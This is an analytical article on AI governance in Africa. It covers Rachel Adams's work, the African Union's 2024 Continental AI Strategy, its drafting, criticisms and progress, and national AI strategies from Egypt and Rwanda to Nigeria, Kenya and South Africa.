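# Rachel Adams on AI policy in Africa: the African Union's strategy and national AI strategies

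## Rachel Adams and the African Observatory on Responsible AI

Rachel Adams is a researcher and policy adviser who works on how African states should govern artificial intelligence (AI). She founded and heads the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in Cape Town, and leads its African Observatory on Responsible AI, a research, policy and training project. "Responsible AI" here means AI built, used and governed in ways that respect human rights. Adams was also one of the lead drafters of the Continental AI Strategy, which the African Union (AU), the organisation of the continent's 55 states, endorsed in July 2024.

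Mauritius published Africa's first national AI strategy in 2018, and by 2025 close to a dozen African countries had one, according to *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025). Far fewer had laws on AI. Several of the governments writing these strategies sought help from outside researchers, including Adams and her colleagues.

The positions of the Global Center on AI Governance are not necessarily ones Adams has argued in her own name, because other people write much of what it publishes. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists more than 45 publications in a year from a team of 13. Leah Junck and Imani Maliti, for instance, wrote its study of South African attitudes to AI, and Samuel Segun led its paper on AI safety in Africa.

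### From human rights to AI policy

Adams came to AI through the humanities and law. According to her profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, she took a first degree in English literature at Royal Holloway, University of London, then a master's in human rights law and a doctorate in jurisprudence (the philosophy of law) at the University of Cape Town. Later biographies list the doctorate as philosophy.

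Her first listed post, from 2012 to 2016, was senior researcher for civil and political rights at the South African Human Rights Commission, the public body that monitors rights in the country. She then spent five years at the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), South Africa's public institute for social research. While there, she published *Transparency: New Trajectories in Law* (2020) and was lead author of *Human Rights and the Fourth Industrial Revolution in South Africa* (2021). In 2021 she moved to Research ICT Africa, a think tank on digital policy, as principal researcher.

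Two ideas from those years recur in the later advice. While still at the HSRC, Adams spoke of an opportunity "to advance truly African values in regulating AI", in remarks the HSRC published after a webinar. She thought these values could come from African human rights law, which gives weight to traditional communities and state sovereignty, and from African ethical systems centred on the community. The second idea appears in the abstract of a separate project at Research ICT Africa, which had a budget of CA$1,247,800 and Adams as principal investigator. The abstract, in AI4D's *Just AI Center*, calls for policy "informed, but not driven, by experiences elsewhere". This allows governments to borrow from Europe or North America, as long as they choose what to borrow based on African conditions.

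Sources differ on when the Global Center on AI Governance was founded. A 2026 speaker biography, Connected Life Summit's *Dr. Rachel Adams*, gives 2023, but the founders' note in the Center's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) gives early 2024. The Center's news list dates the public launch to 16 May 2024, and the Center counts March 2024 to February 2025 as its first year. This makes 2024 the safer date, though 2023 may refer to planning or registration. Most biographies name only Adams as founder, but she signed the founders' note with Fola Adeleke, a researcher on AI governance.

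Since January 2026 Adams has also been a research professor at the University of Cambridge and executive director of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the social effects of AI. Cambridge announced the appointment in the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. Stephen Cave, the centre's academic director, was then serving as co-director of that institute. *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*, the institute's advertisement for the post, offered three days a week for one year from 1 January 2026. Adams has remained chief executive of the Center.

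### The Observatory and its funders

The Observatory is older than the Center that now houses it. It first appears at the HSRC, where an undated project page, *African Observatory on responsible AI*, lists Adams as project leader and names Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, in the project's title. The Observatory most likely started in 2021, since Adams left the HSRC that year and the Observatory's first project report (2024) covers 2021 to 2023. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, gives 2022 instead. That may be when the project became visible at its second host, Research ICT Africa, where the earliest item under the Observatory's tag is from May 2022 and is about the launch of a network of African and Asian policymakers.

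By then Research ICT Africa had taken over the project, with Adams still in charge, according to *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research*, a page by its funder, IDRC. The HSRC seems to have kept some part in it, because a second page on the HSRC's site, *African Observatory on Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AORAI)*, lists Carolina Roscigno and Paul Plantinga as leaders. The Observatory last moved in May 2024, when the Center announced "a new home" for it the day after the Center's own launch. The Observatory has since been one of the Center's two main projects, alongside the Global Index on Responsible AI (the Index), a country-by-country measure of AI governance.

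In its first phase, the Observatory aimed to make Africa a leading voice in global debates on responsible AI by studying the effects of AI on the continent, promoting evidence-based laws and policies suited to local conditions, and training African researchers to influence policy. AI4D Africa's *African Observatory on Responsible AI* sets out the research priorities: the effects of AI on race, gender and ethnicity; its effects on democracy, especially elections; and legislation to hold companies and public bodies to account for their use of AI. One would expect these topics from a former researcher on civil and political rights. The priorities do not include industrial policy, computing power or the growth of local AI companies.

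AI4D's *African Observatory on Responsible AI* describes a broader second phase, which examines both the harms and the opportunities of AI for inequality in Africa and works directly with policymakers at national, regional and global level. Adams leads this phase with Adeleke, according to AI4D's *Rachel Adams*. The Observatory's work now includes university courses, a public opinion survey in South Africa, and assessments for UNESCO of how ready nine countries are to apply its recommendation on AI ethics.

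The money for both phases comes from the Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) programme. IDRC and Sida, the Swedish aid agency, launched it in December 2020 as a four-year programme worth CA$20 million. Policy partners received between CA$300,000 and CA$1.2 million each. Britain joined later. Its Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) and IDRC announced a new partnership at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the second phase began in 2024, according to AI4D's *About* page. FCDO's annual review, *AI for Development* (2025), puts the budget to March 2029 at £63.6 million, of which Britain pays £53 million. The Observatory receives only part of those sums, which also cover university laboratories, innovation networks and research projects across Africa and Asia. When the Center opened, it also named USAID, the American aid agency, as a backer.

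The Observatory's role in the programme includes coordination as well as research. IDRC and the FCDO support three policy hubs, in Senegal, Kenya and South Africa, which advise governments in their regions. The funders gave the Observatory a grant to work with the Senegalese hub, the advocacy firm Niyel, so that the three hubs would coordinate their dealings with governments. The programme also pays for policy work at the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD. A fairly small group of public funders therefore funds advice that reaches African governments through several channels.

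Yilma and Wodajo introduce a set of journal articles that ask, among other things, how far donors, international partners and technology companies softly influence African policy priorities. They do not direct the question at the Observatory, but it applies to a project that aims to strengthen African control over AI policy and gets its core funding from Canada and Britain. I would not infer from the funding alone that the advice serves the donors. The way success is measured is a more concrete problem. The Center both advises governments and compiles the Index, and its funder, the FCDO, judges the policy side of the programme by how many African and Asian countries improve their Index scores.

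### The premise about inequality

The advice rests on the belief that AI that foreign companies design, own and profit from can deepen inequality, both between Africa and richer regions and within African societies, unless African states help set the terms for building and using it. Adams argues this in *The New Empire of AI: The Future of Global Inequality* (Polity Press, November 2024). In the Global Center on AI Governance's *Launch of a new center on equitable AI governance led out of Africa*, she said that people and governments in the "Majority World" (Africa, Asia and Latin America) have far less power than others "to set the terms of the debate on AI". The FCDO similarly worries that without rapid and careful policy, AI could widen gaps between and within countries. But a government that buys its AI systems abroad and employs few specialists may have little leverage over the sellers,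 however good its policy. Adams's answer has been to work with national governments, the AU and global bodies at once, and to train the officials who would have to do the bargaining.

### Who makes AI policy in Africa

The AU can do only part of this. Its Executive Council, a body of ministers from the member states, can endorse a strategy, but it cannot write AI rules into the law of Kenya or Senegal. When it endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, it asked three things of members, as Yilma and Wodajo recount:

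- to support the implementation of the strategy and of the African Digital Compact, a companion document on digital policy;
- to have their diplomats at the United Nations argue for the compact's main recommendations in the talks on a Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted that September;
- to take part in global negotiations on AI governance and promote the strategy there.

The strategy does not require any parliament to pass legislation. It leaves members the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for "domesticating" it, but what that word requires is somewhat unclear. In international law, domesticating an agreement ordinarily means passing legislation to give it effect. Yilma and Wodajo find that the strategy mostly uses the term for something weaker, writing national AI strategies, while a different passage points to the need for new or amended laws on data protection, intellectual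 property and cybersecurity. A government could therefore publish a national strategy, do nothing more, and reasonably claim to have done its part.

The AU can also adopt treaties, which are stronger because they bind the states that ratify them, but its record with digital treaties is discouraging. In 2014 it adopted the Malabo Convention on electronic transactions, personal data and cybercrime. According to Yilma and Wodajo, member states put off ratifying it for ten years and meanwhile passed national laws modelled directly on those of the European Union and the Council of Europe. Yilma and Wodajo expect the same to happen with AI if the continental strategy doesn't offer governments a clear model of its own.

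A national AI strategy is a government's long-term plan. It can promise a regulator, a research fund or a ban on certain uses, but nobody can sue or be fined under it. That requires a law, which creates duties, names the body that enforces them and sets penalties. A strategy often comes first. The European Commission published its AI strategy in 2018, and the European Union's AI Act followed in 2024. Ethiopia has begun to follow the same sequence. Its Council of Ministers endorsed an AI policy in 2024 as a foundation for later legislation, and by 2025 the Ethiopian AI Institute had drafted a bill that prohibits some AI systems, defines the institute's powers as regulator and sets criminal penalties for violations. When Yilma and Wodajo surveyed the continent in 2025, they found only one other AI bill, in Morocco, which had no AI strategy before it. Neither country had yet passed its bill.

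An African state without an AI law may still have laws that apply to AI. More than 35 African countries have data protection laws, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Our Projects*, though their capacity to enforce them varies. These laws govern what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, and data protection authorities enforce them. Kenya's 2019 act applied to Worldcoin, a company that scans people's irises to give them a digital identity, when it began operating there. Yilma and Wodajo summarise a study by Grace Mutung'u, Aaron Martin and Magdalena Brewczynska, who found several breaches of the act and difficulties in enforcing its rules on processing and deleting data.

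These acts apply only to personal data. A lender that scores applicants from their phone records has to comply, but a program that diagnoses crop disease from photographs of leaves is normally not covered, even if its mistakes cause a farmer to lose the harvest.

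## The African Union's Continental AI Strategy

The Continental AI Strategy is the AU's attempt to help governments find and close gaps like that one. Communications ministers first proposed an AI working group in 2019, at a meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, to look into a common African position, and the same ministerial committee approved an outline of the strategy four years later. In February 2024 the Executive Council endorsed the outline and told the AU Commission, the Union's secretariat, to speed up work on a full strategy. According to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the Commission held online consultations on four topics in April and took the final text to the Council in Accra on 18–19 July.

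The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), dated May, came in between. The draft credits UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, with technical and financial support. The published July version credits UNESCO with technical support only, so its readers would not learn that an outside agency had helped pay for the strategy.

### Adams's part in the drafting

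It is hard to tell how much of the text Adams wrote. In May 2024 the Global Center on AI Governance (2024) announced that the AU Commission and UNESCO had appointed her "a lead consultant" to draft the strategy. The Center's first annual report calls her "co-lead drafter" and lists the appointment under August 2024. She can't have started then, because the Council had adopted the text in July.

The Center calls Adams the strategy's "lead drafter", but the AU's acknowledgements list her among more than 40 people thanked for "substantive contributions and inputs". Most of them are from AU bodies, regional blocs and UN agencies. Adams comes last, just after Lishan Adam and Linda Bonyo, with no affiliation given. The two accounts can both be true, because consultants often draft documents that officials then revise and issue as their own. Neither organisation identifies the passages she wrote,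 so the strategy's positions can't be assumed to be hers.

The strategy recommends that African organisations already working on AI governance, "including the African Observatory on Responsible AI", help to carry it out. Adams led the Observatory while she was helping to draft the strategy, which is a conflict of interest regardless of who wrote the recommendation. The Observatory had worked on African AI policy for several years, so there was also an ordinary reason to name it.

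### What the strategy asks for

The summary sets out five aims: use AI for development, reduce its risks, build the capabilities it depends on, cooperate within Africa and beyond, and attract investment. It groups fifteen action areas under these aims, from AI in public services to technical safety standards. The Commission worked quickly, which left inconsistencies in the text. The body lists six aims instead of five, with governance as a separate one. The May draft was even less consistent, as it announced sixteen recommendations and then listed fourteen action areas.

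The section on governance is the most useful part for an official deciding where to start. It recommends that governments first put into force the laws they already have on data protection, consumer protection, competition, intellectual property and cybersecurity, and amend them where AI causes harms they don't cover. Governments should then look for missing rules, such as labour protection for gig workers, standards for governments that buy AI systems, and approval of AI as a medical device. A national AI strategy, written after open public consultation, should set priorities, and impact assessments should test particular systems before and after they go into use.

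The strategy proposes several institutions that would be new to most of the continent. Independent national bodies would oversee AI and offer people redress. Public registers would list the AI systems in use in each country, the groups they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain. An independent continental ethics board would review applications from research groups that want to build large new AI systems with major effects on African societies. It is unclear why a company in California or Shenzhen would apply, since the strategy gives the board no power over groups that don't apply.

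The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030:

- In 2025 and 2026, member states should set up governance frameworks, write national AI strategies, start raising money and train officials. The AU should create an advisory board, choose centres of excellence, and prepare toolkits and funding proposals.
- In 2027, the AU should review progress and refine the indicators it uses to measure it.
- From 2028, members and the AU should carry out the "core projects", which the strategy does not list.

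This puts nearly all the paperwork in the first phase and nearly all the building in the second. The strategy has no budget. It calls for AI development to depend mainly on African governments and companies, so that the continent keeps control, but it describes finance from the African private sector as "insignificant" and so also proposes a regional fund with international and philanthropic money. The AU is to hold two financing forums between 2025 and 2030. The table of contents of the May draft listed an implementation plan with a summary of actions and outcomes. The final version gives the Commission the task of writing a five-year plan.

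### Rights, gender, data and skills

The strategy commits AI in Africa to respecting all the rights in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty, and in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It sorts the risks of AI into four groups: environmental harm; faults in systems, such as bias and privacy breaches; structural harm, such as job losses; and threats to African values, which include election manipulation, unlawful surveillance and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. The last group is unusual because it treats foreign influence through technology as a danger to both democracy and culture. The Center has since used the same four categories, crediting the AU, in its *Submission to the UN call for written input*, prepared for the UN's global dialogue on AI governance.

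Some of the rights language in the executive summary got weaker between the May draft and the final July version. The draft listed "freedom of expression" among the things AI could promote, but the final summary keeps only access to information. The draft also called for companies in the start-up ecosystem to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for possible harms to people's rights and planning how to prevent them. The final summary omits that clause. It also removes "racial stereotypes" from the list of harms that generative AI makes worse, and "ethnic minorities" from the list of groups at risk of discrimination.

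The final summary also drops the draft's two mentions of gender equality, one as an opportunity of AI and the other as part of the ethical principles. Much of this remains in the body of the strategy, which keeps gender equality in its objectives, bans discrimination on grounds including ethnic origin, and recommends assessing effects on women and other groups before and after a system is introduced. It also proposes incentives for AI businesses led by women. I think the changes more likely reflect sensitivities among 55 governments, or simply editing, than a retreat on rights. They still matter because a busy minister is likely to read little beyond the summary.

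The final version is stronger than the draft in one respect, because it devotes a separate action area to the accuracy of public information and to teaching people to judge what they see online.

The strategy notes that a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africans, and calls on countries to protect personal data. It also calls for much more data to be made available, through open government records, shared regional pools and even data markets, because developers can't train useful systems without local data. These aims are compatible if the shared data isn't personal, and the main recommendation does concern non-personal data. The strategy is less clear about where data should be stored. It tells governments to "address issues of localisation", meaning laws that require data, or a copy of it, to stay in the country, but doesn't say whether they should pass such laws. Elsewhere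 it says that data sovereignty rules, along with poor bandwidth, make it difficult for African researchers to use computers abroad, so a government could cite the strategy for or against localisation.

Africa does need foreign computers. According to the strategy, the continent had 1.8% of the world's large data centres in 2023, and these met about 10% of its demand.

The skills section covers many groups besides engineers. It recommends that schools teach computational thinking and coding, and that universities teach the ethics of AI alongside the technology. It also calls for training judges, journalists, members of parliament and diplomats in ways suited to their work. It includes people whom AI strategies often overlook, such as unemployed graduates and those who left school early. It doesn't estimate how many teachers this would take or specify who would pay them.

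### The Center's analysis of August 2024

Five weeks after the Accra meeting, Alayande and Adams published a paper for the Global Center on AI Governance called *Africa Now Has a Continental AI Strategy: What Next?* The Center's notice announcing the paper, *Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024), praises the strategy as "distinctly rights-driven" and inclusive, and welcomes its use of earlier AU work such as the 2022 Data Policy Framework. It also discloses that Alayande and Adams had been "deeply involved" in the drafting and consultation, so their commentary is weak evidence that the strategy is good.

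The notice names data governance and international partnerships as "critical gaps" in the strategy. It does not explain what is missing, but the strategy's text suggests that data localisation, discussed above, may be one omission. On partnerships, the strategy tells governments to seek money, technology and expertise abroad, but says little about which terms to refuse. A government negotiating with a large cloud company would want to know, for example, who may reuse its citizens' data and what happens if it changes supplier.

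Alayande and Adams advise each country to adapt the strategy to its own conditions, starting with data infrastructure and an AI sector open to more people. They use Nigeria's national strategy as a case study in consultation, training and partnership with business. They also present the Observatory as a source of research and training for governments. This is all sensible advice, though the Center is again recommending its own services.

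### Criticisms and replies

The most common objection to the strategy is that it isn't binding. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* argues that regional frameworks need the support of national commitments and strong state institutions. A treaty could bind member states, but the Malabo Convention took nine years to come into force, in June 2023. An AI treaty that took as long would take effect in 2033, and the technology changes within months. Member states also differ greatly in electricity, internet access and legal systems, so a single set of duties would be too weak for some and impossible for others. On balance, the AU was right to begin with a strategy, but it could have asked more of governments in return, such as a yearly public report, which would have taken little effort.

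It's also hard to show that a voluntary strategy has changed what governments do. The Wilson Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa* notes that Ghana is investing in areas named in the strategy, including digital literacy and physical infrastructure. But Ghana would have had good reasons to invest in these anyway.

Another complaint is that the AU's work on AI is scattered. The evidence comes mainly from *Strategic paradox* (2025), Aleksei Turobov's analysis for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge. He read 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024 and traced how their themes changed. Early texts described AI as humanity's "last invention", while later ones dealt with farming, schools and regulation. Apart from the strategy and a few directives, most were communiqués or broader digital policies. Turobov sees in them overlapping drafts, non-binding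 mandates and poor coordination. The article explains little about how he chose or coded the documents, and the count alone doesn't prove much, because any large organisation that issues statements for seven years will produce many of them.

The overlap with the AU's own technology panel is better evidence. The AU High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies' *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa* is a roadmap tied to Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan. It calls itself "This Continental Strategy", which could leave civil servants unsure which continental strategy to follow. *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy*, by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, warns that governments may pick different priorities from the various documents, or give up and copy European rules. CIPIT suggests reading the documents together,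 since the panel's roadmap sets out specific actions where an earlier white paper had only broad goals. That is workable, but governments with few AI specialists would have to reconcile the documents themselves. The overlap was not due to a lack of contact, since the panel works with AUDA-NEPAD, and three of that agency's staff appear in the strategy's acknowledgements.

Turobov's deeper worry is that ambition far exceeds capacity. He quotes an AU figure that about 590 million Africans have no electricity. He also offers the counterargument that the AU uses plans to attract the money and political will that infrastructure requires, so waiting for the infrastructure first would defeat the purpose. This approach can work if someone eventually funds the infrastructure.

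The economic case in the continental strategy is weaker than it looks. Yilma and Wodajo find that African AI policies put considerable emphasis on opportunity, and the strategy does too. It cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $1.5 trillion to the African economy, "or 6% of the continent's GDP", but elsewhere puts the combined GDP of the African free trade area at about $3.4 trillion. Six percent of that is roughly $200 billion, while $1.5 trillion would be 44%. Either one of the figures is wrong or they refer to different things. The drafters acknowledge that evidence on the effects of AI in Africa "is lacking".

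The strategy says little about security for a continent with several active wars. Its one paragraph on military AI mentions autonomous weapons and warns that a system which wrongly predicts a conflict could lead each side to arm against the other. Other AU documents from 2024, which Turobov quotes, are much more concrete. They describe autonomous weapons in Libya and drones that the armed group al-Shabaab uses to watch AU troops, and the AU has called for a binding agreement on such weapons. The strategy includes none of this. It cites a British government paper for its list of threats from generative AI, which is odd for a document whose first principle is "Local First". However, a development strategy is a poor place to settle arms policy, and this one leaves the subject to a future expert group. It is stronger on civilian threats, including fraud, child abuse images and online violence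 against women.

*Beyond the good and bad*, by Pollicy, an African civil society organisation that works on data and technology, considers the strategy from the perspective of the people it is meant to serve. It reports considerable praise for the strategy's timing, since Africa could now plan both to benefit from AI and to protect people from it. Pollicy had earlier wanted to take part in the process. With the Media Institute of Southern Africa and Kristophina Shilongo, it described an open letter in which civil society groups offered to work with the AU on responsible AI. The groups had received no response when that account was written.

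CIPIT likewise concludes that the drafters drew on experts from across the continent but did not adequately consider the most vulnerable users, such as people with disabilities and those in rural areas. The Commission's April consultations are only a partial defence, because it held them online and, by the strategy's own figure, only 40% of Africans used the internet in 2023. A better defence is that national strategies are supposed to follow open public consultation, which gives governments a second chance to hear from the people the Commission missed.

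### Progress by late 2026

The clearest progress is in documents and meetings. In November 2024 Adams and Adeleke took part in a three-day workshop on implementing the strategy, held by the AU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The workshop led to an African Charter on Trustworthy AI, according to the Global Center on AI Governance. In April 2025 Rwanda hosted a continental AI summit in Kigali, which produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. The declaration affirms the strategy's vision and is endorsed by 49 African countries, the AU and the intergovernmental alliance Smart Africa, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). This broad support is a diplomatic success, though the declaration is no more binding than the strategy.

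More governments also have their own stand-alone AI strategies. The AU strategy's annex counted six in July 2024. African Business' *From strategy to sovereignty* (2025) counted at least fifteen in October 2025, but found that implementation "remains inconsistent". The AU isn't responsible for the whole increase, because some of those governments were already drafting their strategies when the Council met in Accra.

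The regional blocs are supposed to connect the AU with its members by holding forums, encouraging investment and supporting common rules. They can build on earlier work such as the Windhoek Statement on AI, which seven Southern African countries agreed at a UNESCO forum in 2022 and which covers data, education and governance. According to the strategy, however, the blocs' digital plans have concentrated on foundations such as infrastructure, skills and regulation.

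African Business' *Africa stakes its claim in global AI governance* (2026) describes a forum promoting another African ethics charter and a governance framework for African nations. The strategy had already called for ethics guidelines adapted to Africa, so governments may soon have three sets of principles to reconcile and still lack the money to apply them.

It is much harder to say whether the promised institutions exist and work. The OECD policy database's entry on the strategy, updated in May 2026, describes its phases and intended governance systems but not what they have achieved, so it gives little evidence of what the Commission has done since. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* points to poor infrastructure, weak institutions and problems with data governance as likely obstacles. These also limit the kinds of regulation a country can realistically run.

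The first phase runs to the end of 2026, so the review due in 2027 will be the strategy's first formal test. It should cover whether the advisory board, the ethics board and the five-year plan are in place, and how much money member states have committed. A count of new national strategies would be easier to produce but far less informative.

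## National AI strategies, from Egypt and Rwanda to South Africa

The continental strategy relies on national strategies to put it into effect. *AI in Africa* (Adams, 2022), a policy brief for the Africa Policy Research Institute in Berlin, reviewed the few national strategies that existed two years before the AU endorsed the continental one. Adams wrote the brief alone, while at Research ICT Africa, so it is better evidence of her own views than the papers she has since co-authored.

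In the brief, Adams defines AI broadly to include the raw materials and labour behind it, and digital identity schemes that collect fingerprints or face scans. She therefore asks what a strategy does for a refugee paid to label images in Kenya's Dadaab camp as well as for a software company in Lagos.

### What Adams found in the first strategies

The Mauritian strategy, a report by a government working group, mostly lists promising uses of AI in manufacturing, health care, financial technology and farming, as well as in smart ports and energy management. It ends with recommendations on skills, research funding, data protection and an ethics committee.

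Egypt's strategy, which Adams dates to July 2021, is more systematic. It has four aims: to use AI in government, to use it for development, to train people of all ages, and to play a leading part in international cooperation. Adams commended it for putting national development first, but left open whether it would address mass surveillance and censorship by the state. Elsewhere in the brief, she advises that AI should serve national priorities. This advice is problematic in Egypt because the government that sets those priorities also carries out the surveillance.

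Rwanda had not finished its AI policy when Adams wrote, although her summary lists it among those already published. The version she described prioritized skills and data, and aimed to spread AI through government and business.

Adams thought these plans could do a lot to protect data and reduce dependence on foreign technology. She found them weaker on the rights of gig workers and data labellers, false information, and facial recognition. Egypt's strategy, for instance, was meant to stop automation from replacing human workers wholesale, but this does not help people in badly paid jobs training the machines.

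According to Adams, women hold most of the low-skilled, repetitive jobs that automation threatens, and governments usually respond to job losses with retraining. But women who also do most of the housework have little or no time to retrain. She gave South Africa's 2019 white paper on science and technology as an example of a policy that overlooks this, and doubted whether Rwanda's policy would do better. She asked for specific measures to bring women into technical work and into decisions about AI.

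### Foreign agreements and Kenya's data rule

In one of the brief's summary points, Adams tells governments not to accept "unfavourable foreign agreements" for AI that conflicts with inclusive development, and cites Egypt's strategy. The section on Egypt doesn't discuss this point, so it is unclear which agreements she had in mind, or whether she cites Egypt as an example to follow or one to avoid. An example to follow seems more likely, given her praise for Egypt.

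By May 2021, 40 African countries had signed agreements under China's Belt and Road Initiative, which brought surveillance cameras, mobile networks and cloud computing to many cities. Adams writes that Ugandan authorities used Huawei's facial recognition to find and arrest opposition supporters around an election. Her American example is Amazon's development in Cape Town, on land that indigenous groups contest. The promise of 8,000 direct jobs was hard to refuse when unemployment was 46.6% on the broader official measure. Neither her brief nor the later AU strategy lists the contract terms a government should reject.

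Some governments have tried to gain leverage by keeping data within their borders. By Adams's account, Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires anyone who transfers personal data abroad to keep a copy in Kenya. A South African draft policy on data and cloud computing went further, covering all data generated in the country, personal or not. The motive is largely economic. Officials hope local firms will find it easier to use data stored nearby, and they resent foreign companies that earn money in a country without renting an office or hiring anyone there.

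Adams had little sympathy for these data localisation rules, calling the wide criticism of them unsurprising and noting the fear that they could help legalise mass surveillance. Another weakness in the economic argument is that storing someone's medical records on a server in Nairobi gives a start-up there no more right to use them. It may also make the records much easier for the police to reach. Localisation might still create some work in data centres, and it can help a regulator who needs to inspect records.

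### Her advice, and what governments did next

Adams told governments to build AI policy on their existing digital plans and to put internet access, public data, computing power and skills first. She also wanted them to cooperate where each is weak alone, such as in taxing social media companies or sharing public data across borders.

Adams considered the European Union's AI Act useful on privacy and free expression, but much less useful on social and economic rights or slow harms such as the loss of local knowledge. The EU's data protection regulation requires African companies that handle Europeans' data to meet European standards, which small firms may be unable to afford. It can also leave Europeans' data better protected in Africa than Africans' own.

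Of the three countries Adams reviewed, Egypt has clearly revised its strategy, issuing a second edition in 2025. According to the OECD, it has since developed Karnak, an Arabic language model that public offices use to process documents. Mauritius planned an update for 2026. The OECD lists no revision for Rwanda and says it adopted the original strategy in 2022, while *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) gives 2023. Rwanda has added ethics guidelines, and its cabinet has approved a national AI agency.

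Kenya had no AI strategy when Adams wrote, but it has moved fairly fast since. It launched a strategy in March 2025, and in February 2026 its Senate received an AI bill that would require risk and human rights assessments. Such bills can still take years to become law.

### Nigeria's draft

The Global Center on AI Governance has held up Nigeria as an example to other countries. In 2024 the Nigerian government convened a four-day workshop to draft a national strategy and appointed Adeleke, the Center's executive director, to take part, according to the Center's *Global Centre on AI Governance Experts Engaged in Key AI Policy Processes* (2024). The government unveiled the draft that August, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Responsible AI is a Strategic Imperative for Africa*.

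The Global Center on AI Governance praised Nigeria's consultation in a notice later that month but did not mention that Adeleke had joined the drafting. The praise may well be deserved, but it came from an organisation that had helped with the work. A workshop of appointed experts is also not evidence of how much influence market traders or trade unions had.

The communications ministry published the final strategy, which runs until 2029, in September 2025. It has three broad objectives (growth, social inclusion and technological leadership) and 34 measures for reaching them. One target is to give 70% of the young workforce basic AI skills. Several references in the copy of the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) on the website of NITDA, the government's IT agency, have access dates of June 2024, so some of the research was already fifteen months old on publication.

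Nigeria's firmest rules on AI are in data protection law rather than its national AI strategy. The Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by automated processing alone, and to contest such decisions. A directive that took effect in September 2025 requires organisations using AI on personal data to test a tool in a low-risk setting, monitor it in use, and stop using it if they can't reduce the risks enough.

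Several bills would go further, including one for a national AI commission and another for a general framework on developing and using AI. Buza and Taha report that all were still before the National Assembly in July 2026. They compared Nigeria with eight other African states, including Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa, and found that none had passed a comprehensive AI law.

### South Africa's withdrawn policy

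South Africa had more specialists to call on than most of its neighbours, but it still had to start again. In 2024 the National Advisory Council on Innovation appointed Adams, Adeleke and Mark Gaffley, all from the Center, to a working group on a national AI strategy, which first met that April. A different body, the communications department, published a policy framework the same year. It is unclear how much the working group influenced the framework or the draft that followed, so the merits and faults of those documents can't be attributed to Adams.

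The government gazetted its draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026. The draft proposed creating a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an AI Regulatory Authority. The government withdrew the draft on 26 April because it contained invented references. The mistake was especially awkward in a policy on AI because language models are known for inventing plausible citations.

A review panel followed, led by Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand. The government has also moved towards separate strategies for each sector. A new draft is not due before March 2027, almost three years after the working group first met.

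False references make it hard to trust anything in the draft that relied on evidence. Officials who miss an invented article may also struggle to check a supplier's claims about the accuracy of a fraud detection system. The proposals could still be good, because whether a country needs an AI regulator is a judgement about its institutions, and a sound argument for one could hold without those references.

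Adams's published advice supports parts of the draft, though not necessarily the three new institutions it proposes. She has long wanted independent oversight, and in 2022 she asked governments to make sure that human rights and data protection bodies could use their existing powers. South Africa already has a data protection law and a human rights commission, and a new regulator would compete with them for the same few specialists.

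Sector strategies are attractive because a health regulator knows far more about diagnostic software than a general AI office would. They work less well when a harm crosses sectors, as in Adams's South African example. In 2012 the social security agency hired Cash Paymaster Services to pay welfare grants through a digital identity system. The company's parent, Net1, used data on about 18 million recipients to sell them loans, then took repayments directly out of their grants, leaving some people with almost nothing each month. The harm involved welfare, payments and consumer credit, and it took a series of court cases to deal with it.

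### Is it too early to regulate?

*African countries are racing to create AI strategies*, an unsigned article from 2025 or later on the Global Center on AI Governance's website, argues that governments are adding AI plans to digital plans they never carried out. It also warns that attention to AI can crowd out other technologies that would do more good, and that interest may shift away from AI before the strategies deliver anything.

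Zambia is one of the article's two main examples. Its government launched a strategy in November 2024 with technical help from the Tony Blair Institute and contributions from Finland and USAID. The strategy was to run only until 2026, with separate goals for the first 100 days, the first year and the second. That is too little time to give a country reliable electricity and rural internet access. The article also questions whose priorities prevail when foreign organisations help to write such plans.

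The article is less critical of Kenya, because the government first assessed the country's strengths and weaknesses and held interviews, town hall meetings and online surveys. But it warns that such consultations tend to reach a small elite. It recommends applying existing legal tools to the problems AI causes and fitting technology policy into national development plans, which is close to what Adams advised in 2022.

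An AI law written now may suit the wrong technology, and overly cautious rules could keep out useful systems. Regulators also lack people who can assess AI. After a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi with officials from 12 African countries, the OECD concluded that most governments don't need a comprehensive AI law immediately and may do better to enforce and adapt the laws they have. It also concluded that regulation need not come at the expense of innovation, since predictable rules can reassure investors.

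The Center's article also raises the question of how governments would enforce new AI laws when they have struggled to enforce their data protection acts. Most governments probably wouldn't, at least for some years. That is a good reason for a country with few regulators to put off a large AI statute, but not to put off less demanding duties, such as requiring ministries to publish a list of the AI systems they use. Only 18% of the countries in the latest edition of the Index require that sort of disclosure.

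### How the Index scores African states

The Center published that edition in July 2026. It based the indicators on international commitments, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the OECD's AI principles. The indicators cover topics such as children's rights, labour protection and the disclosure of government algorithms. The Center hired one local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence, and reviewers checked it. The evidence covers 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025.

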